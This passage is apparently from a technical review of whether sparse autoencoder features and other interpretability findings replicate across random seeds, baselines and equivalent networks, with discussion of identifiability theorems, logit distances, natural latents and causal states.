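Their evidence is also less relevant to differences between seeds than the paper's title may suggest. When they compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, 94% of the features had a counterpart with similarity above 0.7. The stitching results are evidence that the dictionaries are incomplete, and the meta-SAE results are evidence that their features can be divided, but neither rules out that SAEs of a fixed size would learn the same dictionary from different seeds.

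### Concepts that form curves

Some concepts may not divide naturally into single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) collected activations from Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as a day, a year, a temperature or a colour. The activations formed curves and surfaces on which similar values lay close together. Moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the network's output smoothly, so the shape appears to matter to the computation.

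An SAE can represent a curve with a small group of features that together span the flat space containing it. The same features are then active at every point, and only their strengths change. Or it can tile the curve, with each feature covering one stretch. In the Llama SAEs, some year features responded to the final digit, so they were active on years ten apart, while others carried information about the decade.

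Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal encoder finds the compact solution under three conditions: the reconstruction error is low, some k features span the k-dimensional space of the curve, and the cosine between any two directions in the dictionary is less than 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value. For a curve in a plane, that limit is 1/3, which rules out dictionaries with close variants of the same feature.

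On artificial data with 48 known shapes, SAEs came closest to the compact solution with about four active features. On Llama, Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs and analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. Even these needed far more features for each curve than the curve's dimension. They mixed the two solutions, using many overlapping and partly redundant features, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution.

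The paper suggests that dictionaries are unstable because many sets of tiles can cover one curve equally well, as with the two dictionaries for the circle. Different seeds can therefore give different but equally valid results. This explanation is plausible, but the Llama experiments don't test it directly because they varied the design, size and sparsity of the SAEs rather than their seeds.

Because of the same geometry, two tilings could reconstruct the days of the week equally well, yet editing one feature could have different effects in each. Strengthening one tile can push an activation off the curve instead of along it, which Bhalla and colleagues suggest is why steering with single features is often unreliable.

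### An effect that returned without its features

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, report a case where an edit's effect replicated although the features did not. They studied small networks trained to solve differential equations, such as the one for heat flow. For each of six equations, they trained three networks with different seeds, then trained three SAEs with different seeds on each network.

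The SAEs learned almost completely different directions. After one-to-one matching, the average cosine was 0.35, and only 1.5% of pairs exceeded 0.7. Two random sets of 512 directions in the networks' 128 dimensions, matched the same way, would average about 0.25.

For each physical quantity, such as the steepness of the solution, Patil and colleagues found the feature whose activity followed it most closely. They ablated this feature and measured the smallest share of the domain that contained 80% of the resulting change. This share averaged 0.32 for SAE features and 0.59 for principal components, a standard set of directions ordered by variance. They report that the SAE figure varied little between networks for four of the six equations, and conclude that localisation is a property of the network rather than of any one dictionary.

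That conclusion needs more support. The paper reports variation between networks below 0.05, but its main results show spreads of 0.11 to 0.33, which also include differences between physical quantities. As described, the localisation measurements use only the first SAE for each network, so they test variation across network seeds, not across the SAE seeds where features failed to match.

There is also a simpler explanation for the localisation. The networks' last step is linear, so ablating feature k changes the output by

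Δu = f_k · (W_out d_k)

where f_k is the feature's strength at a given point and W_out holds the fixed output weights. In the five equations with a single output, the map of the change is just a map of where the feature was active, multiplied by a constant. Any feature that is active in only a small region will look localised. Patil and colleagues compared the chosen features with others that had similar average activity but no special relation to the quantity. By the paper's own definition of the score, these controls were more localised on average in four of the six equations, although the text reads the sign the other way. What returned across networks may have been the sparseness of SAE features and not anything about the physics.

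### When random dictionaries do as well

The main objection to the pragmatic view generalises this problem. If a random dictionary scores nearly as well as a trained one, two trained dictionaries can get equal scores even if neither has learned anything about the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests for this by fixing parts of an SAE at random values and training the rest.

The first baseline, the frozen decoder, has random directions, and training only determines when each one is active. In the frozen encoder, the patterns of activity come from random weights, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the directions. The soft-frozen decoder lets directions move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

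The table shows results on one layer of Gemma 2 2B for SAEs with 73,728 features and an average of 160 active per token. The SAEs use BatchTopK, a version of TopK that lets the number of active features vary between tokens. All figures are averages over three SAE seeds.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | RAVEL edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
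| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's summary, the baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on edits, against 0.72 for trained SAEs on both. But the two baseline scores come from different baselines. The frozen decoder does well on one-feature probing and poorly on edits, and the soft-frozen decoder does the opposite, so no single baseline matches trained SAEs on every target.

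RAVEL's edit score averages two results, whether the intended answer changed and whether the others stayed the same. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, because it fails completely on the first and succeeds completely on the second. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore close to the score for no effect. At a later layer of the same network, trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the baselines 0.49 to 0.51, so that near-tie is very little evidence about any of them.

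The soft-frozen result is harder to dismiss, but this baseline can learn more than its name suggests. A unit-length direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of length 0.6. That allows a cosine of 0.6 with any target at right angles to the start, and in 2,304 dimensions nearly every target is close to a right angle. Raising the minimum cosine to 0.95 limits the learned component to 0.31. The edit score then fell only to 0.68, while explained variance dropped to 0.69, so good edits on this test evidently don't require well-learned directions.

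The trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, which covered two networks. It was significantly better on one-feature probing in 21 of them and on edits in 20. With three seeds per SAE, the other results are inconclusive and do not prove equal performance.

Random baselines thus fail most clearly on explained variance. But the paper's artificial data showed that a dictionary can score well on this measure while recovering the true features poorly. When some features were much more common than others, even TopK recovered only 43% of them, and the other designs recovered 7–9%, mostly the most common ones. Two dictionaries could therefore explain the same share of the variance and both miss nearly all the rare features.

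### Plausible labels on untrained networks

Labels are open to a similar objection. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs as usual, but on randomised versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some versions had the weights from before training, and others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones.

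For each SAE, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled 100 features. It then read passages with certain tokens highlighted and used the label to judge whether the highlights were correct. Scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped in the largest Pythia model, while the gap was wider in the smallest models. A control that gave every token fresh random noise as input scored near chance.

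The labels on random networks need not be wrong. A random network still gives the same word a similar activation each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that word, and a label naming the word will be accurate. But the feature reflects the text and not anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token t in its strongest examples. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In random networks, it was generally lower and did not show this rise.

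Average label scores also count every feature equally, so two dictionaries with the same average could differ in the features that matter most to an explanation. Zhang and Wang found that the ten most frequently active features supplied a median of 7.8% of a dictionary's total activity on an input, and more than 30% in some SAEs. The features that contributed most tended to be harder to interpret and more redundant.

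### Targets that random baselines fail

Defenders of the pragmatic view can answer that these results discredit particular targets, not the standard itself. Equal prediction has value if random baselines do badly on the target. Next-token loss meets this requirement in the comparison by Heap and colleagues, since an untrained network predicts badly with or without the reconstruction and so has no performance to recover. On a trained network, next-token loss distinguishes trained dictionaries from random ones less clearly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found only modest losses for the frozen baselines there, and the soft-frozen decoder roughly matched a trained ReLU SAE.

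*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) sets a more demanding target, using SAE features to match items in tasks that include formal mathematics and terms from different languages. It scores the matches by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the correct match. The trained SAE scored higher than a random dictionary with the same number of features, sparsity and weighting in 16 of 17 comparisons. On formal mathematics, the gap was between 0.10 and 0.55. The random dictionary also scored lower than the original activations on every task. The researchers had fixed in advance how many wins would support their claim and how many ties would make them withdraw it.

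Random baselines can also help researchers choose the test. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations on images. Scores based on matching features to human-annotated concepts dropped sharply without training, but an existing score called MS hardly changed. Equal MS scores would therefore be poor evidence of replication.

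A test's result also depends on its settings. In a separate experiment on AION-1, Kendiukhov edited activations by adding the average difference between those with a correct map and those with a shifted one. At moderate strength, this direction restored 46% of the lost brightness estimate, while a random direction of equal length restored 5%. At twice the strength, the figures were 89% and 66%, so a random direction achieved most of the stronger edit's effect.

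Finally, equal scores are evidence of equivalence only if the test is precise enough, because a noisy test makes almost any two dictionaries look alike. Chanin ran each SAEBench test five times on the same SAE to find how far apart two scores must be before the difference is reliable. The threshold for one-feature probing was 0.035, slightly more than the 0.03 by which the trained SAE beat random directions in the table above, so a single pair of runs could not reliably distinguish a trained dictionary from a random one. Using 113 datasets instead of 5 lowered the threshold to 0.004.

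## The view that findings need match only up to a stated transformation

On a third view, a replication must establish how two descriptions are related, which equal scores alone don't do. A researcher first states which transformations would leave the finding intact. A second result then replicates the first if one of those transformations turns the first result into the second, or the reverse. Both earlier views fit this form. Song and colleagues allow reordering and rescaling, while predictive equivalence allows any change that keeps the score on the chosen target.

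In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) choose which transformations to allow using a rule from identifiability theory, which studies how far a model's predictions determine its internals. The rule is that a comparison between networks should ignore any change to a network's internal representation that never alters its output.

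For "the same" to have its ordinary meaning, the list of allowed changes must include making no change, the reverse of each change, and any two changes made in succession. Rotations meet this requirement, but matching by the customary cosine cut-off of 0.7 does not. A feature in one run can be 45 degrees from its counterpart in a second run, which is 45 degrees from its counterpart in a third, while the first and third are at right angles and so have a cosine of 0. The first and second features then pass the cut-off, as do the second and third, but the first and third fail it.

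### From strict to loose

The table lists the main candidate transformations. The columns of A are feature directions, and an activation is x = Af, where f is a list of feature strengths. Every row also allows the reordering and rescaling in the first row.

| Allowed change | Form | What it preserves | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering and positive rescaling | A′ = APD | Each feature's direction and when it is active | Numbering and units of strength |
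| Rotation or reflection | A′ = QA, with QᵀQ = I | Angles between features | The directions themselves and any link to particular neurons |
| Any invertible linear map | A′ = MA | Feature strengths and whatever a linear classifier can read | Angles and nearest neighbours |
| Same subspace | A′ = AC, with C invertible | The plane or larger flat space that a group of features spans | Individual features and when each is active |
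| Same information | f′ = h(f), with h one-to-one | Whatever some decoder could recover | Any simple way of reading it |

The order runs only roughly from strictest to loosest, because a shared subspace fixes where in activation space a group of features lies, which a rotation doesn't necessarily do.

A general linear map can greatly change the angles between features. For example, two features along (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. Stretching the first axis tenfold moves them to (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98. Anyone comparing directions would take them for near-duplicates, although each is still active on the same inputs.

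Researchers disagree about which transformations to allow. Nielsen and colleagues report that Kornblith and colleagues argue for allowing only rotations and reflections, partly because the relative scale of activations matters for tasks. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) allows any invertible linear map, because its aim is for two representations to be interchangeable for telling classes apart. A linear classifier separates classes at a flat boundary, w·x = b. If a second network's activations are x′ = Mx, the boundary (M⁻ᵀw)·x′ = b sorts every input the same way, where M⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of M. Nielsen and colleagues treat the best choice as an open question that depends on the purpose of the comparison.

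Loose standards are also easier to pass by chance. If two networks have 768-dimensional activations and a researcher compares them on 768 inputs or fewer, some invertible linear map will normally fit perfectly, whatever the networks have learned. The map therefore has to be tested on inputs that weren't used to fit it. At the loosest level, any two networks that never give two texts the same activation carry the same information about which text they received, so even untrained networks could pass. Similarly, the two three-direction dictionaries for the circle span the same plane, but so do any two directions in that plane that aren't on one line.

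### What identical predictions determine

For one common kind of network, a theorem identifies the right level. A language model's last step compares its final representation of the text, r(x), with a vector g(y) for each token y:

p(y | x) = exp(r(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(r(x)·g(y′))

The sum runs over all tokens y′. The dot product r(x)·g(y) is the score, or logit, of token y, and the formula turns the scores into probabilities. Many image classifiers have the same form, with class labels in place of tokens.

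The theorem needs a diversity condition. The representations must span all m of their dimensions, and so must the differences between token vectors. This requires more tokens than dimensions, which OpenAI's GPT-2 easily has, with about 50,000 tokens. Suppose that one network satisfies the condition and a second, also with m dimensions, assigns exactly the same probabilities on every input. Then there is an invertible matrix M such that, for every text x and token y,

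r(x) = M r′(x) and g(y) − g(y₀) = M⁻ᵀ(g′(y) − g′(y₀))

where y₀ is any fixed reference token and the primes mark the second network.

The proof is short. Comparing the log-probability of a token with that of the reference token cancels the sum in the formula:

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = r(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

The left side is the same for both networks, so the right side must be too. Choose m tokens whose differences from y₀ are linearly independent, and make those differences the columns of a matrix G, with G′ for the second network. This gives Gᵀr(x) = G′ᵀr′(x). Since G is invertible,

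r(x) = (Gᵀ)⁻¹G′ᵀ r′(x)

and the matrix in front of r′(x) is M. It must be invertible, because otherwise the first network's representations could not fill all m dimensions.

Predictions alone can't determine anything stricter. Suppose a network's final representation is (a, b), where a measures how French a text is and b how legal it is, and a token's vector is (g₁, g₂). A second network could use (a, a + b) with the token vector (g₁ − g₂, g₂). Its score is

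a(g₁ − g₂) + (a + b)g₂ = ag₁ + bg₂

which is the first network's score, so every prediction is identical. In the first network, making a text more French moves the representation along (1, 0), at right angles to the "legal" direction (0, 1). In the second it moves the representation along (1, 1), at a cosine of 0.71 to the "legal" direction. The second neuron, which measured only legal content in the first network, now responds to both. The finding that a linear classifier can read legal content from the final representation replicates, but the finding that neuron 2 measures it does not.

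*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to networks that differ in dimension or fail the diversity condition. If two such networks make the same predictions, only the parts of their representations that affect those predictions need to match, up to an invertible linear map. For example, if a network's representations fill three dimensions but the differences between its token vectors all lie in one plane, the component perpendicular to that plane never affects a prediction. That component could be any function of the text, and another network with the same predictions could omit it.

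Marconato and colleagues then ask which findings every network with the same predictions must share. In one case, a linear probe on a text's representation has to recover the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the network would give if the question "Is the text written in English?" followed the text. They prove that such a probe works in all equivalent networks or in none, provided the property being probed depends only on the part of the representation that affects scores.

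Another familiar finding concerns word pairs. In some models, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference for "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the part that affects scores, the two are parallel exactly when one constant β satisfies

log [p(easy | x) / p(easiest | x)] = β log [p(lucky | x) / p(luckiest | x)]

for every text x. This equation mentions only predictions, so any network with the same predictions must satisfy it. The complete vectors can still be parallel in one network and not in another, because their components outside that part are unconstrained.

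A linear map between two representation spaces also doesn't determine a dictionary for either. Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem could determine one, under its own strict assumptions. If r(x) = Af exactly, with f sparse and A satisfying the spark condition, then r′(x) = (M⁻¹A)f. The second network's representations are therefore built from the same sparse feature strengths f, and M⁻¹A also satisfies the spark condition. With enough suitable data, the two theorems together imply that each feature in one dictionary has a counterpart in the other that is active on the same texts, although the cosines between counterparts could be low. In this idealised case, researchers would find the match by comparing when features are active, but could miss it if they compared only directions.

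The theorem covers only the final representation, and researchers usually train SAEs on earlier layers, so it does not apply to most of the SAE evidence. Nielsen and colleagues describe the equivalent question for those layers as an open problem. The theorem is also irrelevant to two SAEs trained on the same network, because the activations are already identical.

### Close predictions with unrelated representations

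Two separately trained networks never make exactly the same predictions, so the practical question is whether nearly identical predictions imply nearly equivalent representations. Researchers usually measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)]

averaged over inputs. It is zero when the predictions are identical. Nielsen and colleagues prove that it can be as small as one likes while no linear map relates the representations. They build the two networks as follows, here with two-dimensional representations and four labels as an example.

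1. Give every label vector the same length s and its own direction, and point each input's representation closest to the vector of its correct label. In the example, labels 1 to 4 lie at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and each representation has length one and points exactly at its label.
2. Create the second network by permuting the label vectors. Here labels 3 and 4 trade places.
3. Move each representation with its label, keeping its length and its angle to the label vector.
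4. Lengthen all label vectors in both networks and leave the representations where they are.

In both networks an input's correct label scores s, the two neighbouring labels score 0 and the opposite label scores −s. The networks give the correct label the same probability and differ only in how they rank the wrong ones. For an input with label 1, the first network considers label 3 the least likely and the second considers label 4 the least likely. The KL divergence comes to

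s(1 − e⁻ˢ) / (eˢ + 2 + e⁻ˢ)

It is 0.13 at s = 3 and 0.0005 at s = 10, because the wrong labels' probabilities shrink exponentially while the gaps between their scores grow only in proportion to s.

The representations do not change. In the first network, the inputs for labels 1 and 3 point in opposite directions, and any linear map would keep them opposite. In the second network they are at right angles, so no linear map relates the two networks' representations.

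Nielsen and colleagues' general proof rules out even a continuous map from the first network's representations to the second's. In the proof, some inputs lie just on either side of the boundary between two labels and have almost the same representation in the first network. The permutation then moves one label's inputs and leaves the other's in place, so inputs that are close together in the first network are far apart in the second.

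They also simulated a pair of networks of this kind. The table gives the mean canonical correlation, which finds the directions in the two spaces along which the representations correlate best, then repeats this for the remaining directions and averages the results. It is 1 when an invertible linear map relates the representations and near 0 when they have almost no linear relation. (In the four-label example it is 0.5, because one pair of directions agrees perfectly and the other not at all.)

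| Length of label vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The KL divergence falls by a factor of nearly 10,000, but the representations remain almost completely unrelated. The same construction works for training loss. If each input has one correct label, two networks can both come arbitrarily close to the best possible loss and still have representations that no linear map relates. This could also happen in language models, because for many texts all but a few next tokens have negligible probability.

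A constructed example can't show how often training produces such pairs. Nielsen and colleagues looked for one among image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They restricted the final representation to two dimensions so they could plot it. In one network the cluster of truck images lay between automobiles and ships, and in a retrained one it lay between automobiles and horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

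This pair is good evidence that equal performance doesn't guarantee similar representations. However, the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, more than in the first row of the table, so the pair isn't an example of small divergence. The networks were about equally good on average but made quite different predictions on individual images. Fitting ten classes into a plane may also force arbitrary choices about which clusters are neighbours, and a network with hundreds of dimensions would have more room to arrange them.

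### Distances that take unlikely labels into account

The KL divergence multiplies each log-ratio by the label's probability, so it gives almost no weight to labels to which both networks assign very low probability. In the proof of the linear theorem, each label supplies one equation for the representation, so all labels count equally. A distance between the networks' outputs must therefore also give weight to unlikely labels if it is to bound how much their representations differ.

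Nielsen and colleagues' first solution is the log-likelihood variance distance. For each label y, its main term is the standard deviation, across inputs, of

log p(y | x) / ψ(y) − log p′(y | x) / ψ′(y)

Here ψ(y) is the standard deviation of log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) across inputs, and ψ′(y) is the same quantity for the second network. The full distance takes the largest such value over labels, makes a similar comparison with inputs and labels swapped, and adds smaller terms so that only identical predictions have distance zero. In the simulated pair, the distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence went to zero.

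They prove that if this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the m-dimensional representations is at most 2mε, after a linear change of coordinates that the label vectors determine. Since the dissimilarity can't exceed 1, the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2m), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.0007 for 768. The CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55, so the bound was uninformative for that pair.

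Training may still bring networks closer together than the theory requires. In an artificial classification task with two-dimensional representations, Nielsen and colleagues trained networks from 20 seeds at each of several widths from 16 to 256. Wider networks had closer predictions, as measured by the new distance, and more similar representations.

A simpler distance followed in Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. They shift each network's logits so that they average zero on every input, then take the root mean squared difference d between the two networks' lists of logits. The bound is

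mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (mμ)

where μ is the variance of the first network's logits along the weakest of the m directions in which they vary. In the four-label example, d² = 2s² and μ = s², so the bound is 0 for any s. Lengthening the label vectors makes the KL divergence tiny but doesn't produce a false guarantee here.

A small KL divergence can guarantee a small logit distance if both networks give every label a probability of at least some τ below one third:

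d² ≤ (4(log τ)² / τ) · KL

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, and at that value the factor in front of KL is about 23 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.0001 would guarantee only that d² is below about 2,300. Real language models give many tokens far lower probabilities, which weakens the guarantee further.

The 2026 paper also tests what happens to a typical interpretability finding. The researchers trained a "teacher" network on artificial bird images to represent both the bird's class and an attribute such as crest colour. They then trained "students" to imitate only the teacher's class predictions, some by minimising the KL divergence and others by matching logits. Finally, they tested whether a linear classifier could read the attribute from each network's final representation.

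| Network | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing would give an attribute accuracy of about 0.03, so the attributes were barely linearly readable in the student, even though it classified birds slightly better than its teacher. Nielsen and colleagues prove that if a linear probe recovers a concept exactly in one network, the error of the best probe in the other is at most a constant times d², where d is the logit distance between the networks.

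However, the experiment doesn't compare students with equal KL divergence from the teacher. On this dataset, the students trained on logits also had lower KL divergence, so part of the difference may come from easier optimisation. The experiment is strong evidence that equal accuracy doesn't prove two networks encode the same concepts, but weaker evidence about how much their concepts could differ if their KL divergence were equally small. Nielsen and colleagues have yet to run such experiments on language models. They also cite reports that ordinary training produces linearly similar representations. Their theory doesn't explain this, but early training dynamics might.

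### Different hidden variables with the same predictions

The results so far depend on how a network computes its scores. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when it is possible to translate between probabilistic models of any form. They start from an indeterminacy that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised, which is that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions but have radically different internal structures.

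In Wentworth and Lorell's setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Both latents must satisfy mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent is known, so the latent accounts for everything they have in common. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses. She gets it exactly when her latent also satisfies redundancy, which means that X₁ alone determines it and so does X₂ alone. A latent with both properties is called a natural latent.

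Redundancy means Alice can compute her latent as either f₁(X₁) or f₂(X₂) and always get the same value. Mediation means X₁ and X₂ are independent once Bob's latent is known, so the two computed values are then independent too. Two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if they are constant, so Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's.

No weaker condition is enough. Bob could choose X₁ as his latent, since knowing X₁ leaves nothing about it uncertain, and he could choose X₂ for the same reason. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents have natural latents, each latent determines the other, so they match up to relabelling.

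The argument also gives a one-way result that may be more useful for single features. If a variable is redundant but doesn't mediate, every latent that does mediate still determines it. Suppose X₁ and X₂are the two halves of a document. You can usually tell the language from either half, but the halves also share a topic, so the language alone doesn't account for everything they have in common. Any latent that accounts for everything they have in common must also determine the language, at least approximately.

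Wentworth and Lorell work out an approximate case with a coin whose bias is unknown and initially equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is the more common side, then does the same with a second batch. The batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between them exactly. The first batch's median is almost redundant, because the more common side is nearly always the same in both batches. Given the second batch, the average remaining uncertainty about that median is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip.

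Their theorem says that someone who knows the bias is uncertain about the median, on average, by at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here that is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. A rough check supports the figure of 0.058. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6% of the time and leaves about 1 bit of uncertainty, or about 0.06 bits on average. The median can't be translated back into the bias, because it doesn't reveal whether the coin lands heads 60% or 90% of the time.

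Often there is no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the observations are independent once that shared value is known. Suppose two fair yes-or-no observations agree 90% of the time. Every combination of answers can occur, so the only shared function is a constant, which can't explain why they usually agree. Alice could use X₁ as her latent and Bob could use X₂. Each latent fully accounts for the correlation, and Alice and Bob make identical predictions. But knowing one latent leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other, so there is no exact translation between them.

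Approximate natural latents are more common. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk is enough to determine the temperature, and the detailed states of distant chunks are roughly independent once the temperature is known. They don't test the theory on trained networks. To do so, a researcher would have to choose the two observations and show that the latent fully explains their connection. Few SAE features have such evidence. Even a successful test would show only that two latents carry the same information. This is the loosest standard in the table because the function from one latent to the other can take any form.

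### Grouping histories by the future they predict

Computational mechanics, an approach to finding structure in sequences, gets a unique answer from prediction by adding a requirement of minimality. As Shalizi sets out in lecture slides, following Crutchfield and Young's work of 1989, two histories belong to the same causal state when they give the same probabilities for the future:

P(future | history u) = P(future | history v)

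This rule divides all possible histories into groups called causal states. A sequence of independent coin flips has one causal state, since no history changes the odds, and a repeating pattern of period p has p states.

A less trivial example is a sequence of 0s and 1s in which a 1 is always followed by a 0, while a 0 is followed by either digit with equal probability. The causal states are "the last digit was 0" and "the last digit was 1". Another model could group histories by their last two digits, giving 00, 10 and 01. It predicts equally well, but separating 00 from 10 is unnecessary because both give the same probabilities for what follows. Its three groups are equally common, so recording which one a history is in takes log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The causal states occur two-thirds and one-third of the time, so recording them takes only 0.92 bits on average.

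In *Computational Mechanics* (1999), Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that, under fairly mild statistical conditions, causal states are the smallest grouping of histories with full predictive power and the only one of that size. A grouping loses predictive power if it combines histories with different futures, so every group in an equally predictive grouping must fit inside a single causal state. Merging the redundant groups then gives back the causal states. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) therefore describes the causal states and the transitions between them as a canonical representation.

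This is a better case for equal prediction than the SAE score comparisons, because the target is the whole distribution of the future. Shalizi points out in his slides that a summary that keeps all the information about the future is enough to minimise any loss function for predicting it.

Causal states have to be functions of the past, so they exist in many cases where natural latents don't. In the digit sequence, the last digit makes the past and future independent, but so does the next digit. Neither determines the other, because a 0 can come before or after either digit. The answer is unique only because causal states use the last digit, so two models that summarise different sides of the sequence could both be minimal and still not translate into each other.

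The definition of the states also doesn't refer to a network's coordinates. A network could give each state its own direction, place the states along a curve or spread them over many neurons. It could also keep distinctions that prediction doesn't need. Two networks may therefore track the same causal states even if none of their feature directions match.

Shalizi and Crutchfield say that causality enters their theory of causal states only in an extremely weak sense, as one kind of event regularly following another. *Causal blankets* (2020) adds that causal states are guaranteed to support counterfactual claims only when the system is fully observed. If the observer sees only part of the system, causal states are still the best predictors, but that is not enough to establish what an edit would do.

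## How many features return when only the random seed changes

Retraining an SAE from a new seed is the mildest test of replication because only the SAE's starting weights change. Even here, the three views differ on whether a feature that doesn't return counts as a failure to replicate.

### From two runs to nine

Paulo and Belrose trained their main SAEs on 8 billion tokens of Pythia-160M's training text. Each was a TopK SAE with 32,768 features that reconstructed the output of the model's sixth feed-forward block. Two SAEs trained with different seeds shared 42% of their features, counting a feature as shared only if both its encoder and decoder matched. The figure was lower for Llama 3 8B, at 30%, using SAEs with 131,000 features.

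Paulo and Belrose wrote in their preprint that close to 60% of learned features might therefore depend on the seed. The same passage of the published version omits this remark. One pair of runs can't establish how many do, because it doesn't show whether every feature has the same 42% chance of returning or some features always return and others never do.

They therefore trained seven more SAEs and compared all 36 pairs. If each feature had an independent 42% chance of a match in every new run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would have no match in any of the other eight SAEs. The actual share was about 35%, so some features are far more likely to return than others. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that reaches zero, though nine runs are too few to extrapolate from with much confidence. Together, the nine dictionaries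 held roughly 100,000 features found only once, about three times the capacity of one dictionary.

The overlap between seeds fell with larger dictionaries and with larger k, the number of active features, but rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose take that rise as a sign that feature absorption is not the main cause of the differences between seeds, since absorption gets worse with longer training.

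Features that don't return can still have good labels. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters labelled each feature from 40 examples, then used the label to predict which of 200 passages activated the feature. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Features found in more SAEs scored higher on average, but many found in only one also scored well. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865. The feature matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside words.

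Paulo and Belrose picked these pairs for their contrast, so the examples don't show how common such pairs are. They do show that a single run can miss features people would find meaningful. This is a reason not to treat one dictionary as a complete list of features, whatever it implies about the features the dictionary does contain.

### Stable and unstable features in 96 runs

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured each feature's chance of returning directly. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token, and a billion training tokens. They then took one SAE as the anchor and estimated a reappearance probability for each of its features:

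p̂ = (number of other SAEs with a direction at a cosine of at least 0.7 to the feature) / 95

In the paper, a feature counts as stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable. The remaining 38% return in some runs and not in others. The average p̂ across all features was about 0.75, so these must have averaged roughly 0.6. The paper's comparison of layers and sizes gives 45% stable and 8% unstable for the same layer, dictionary size and k. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the shares may be uncertain by several percentage points.

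The unstable features matter less than their number suggests because they are active less often than the stable ones. The average unstable feature was active on 0.18% of tokens, and the average stable one on 0.44%. Multiplying these rates by the number of features of each kind implies that about 38 of the 64 features active on a typical token are stable and about 3 are unstable.

The two groups also respond to different things. Labels for unstable features typically concern spelling, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", while stable features more often respond to phrases or grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. After seeing 100 sorted examples, OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted 100 features with 88% accuracy from their labels alone. A language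 model also wrote the labels, but the difference between the groups is too large to ignore.

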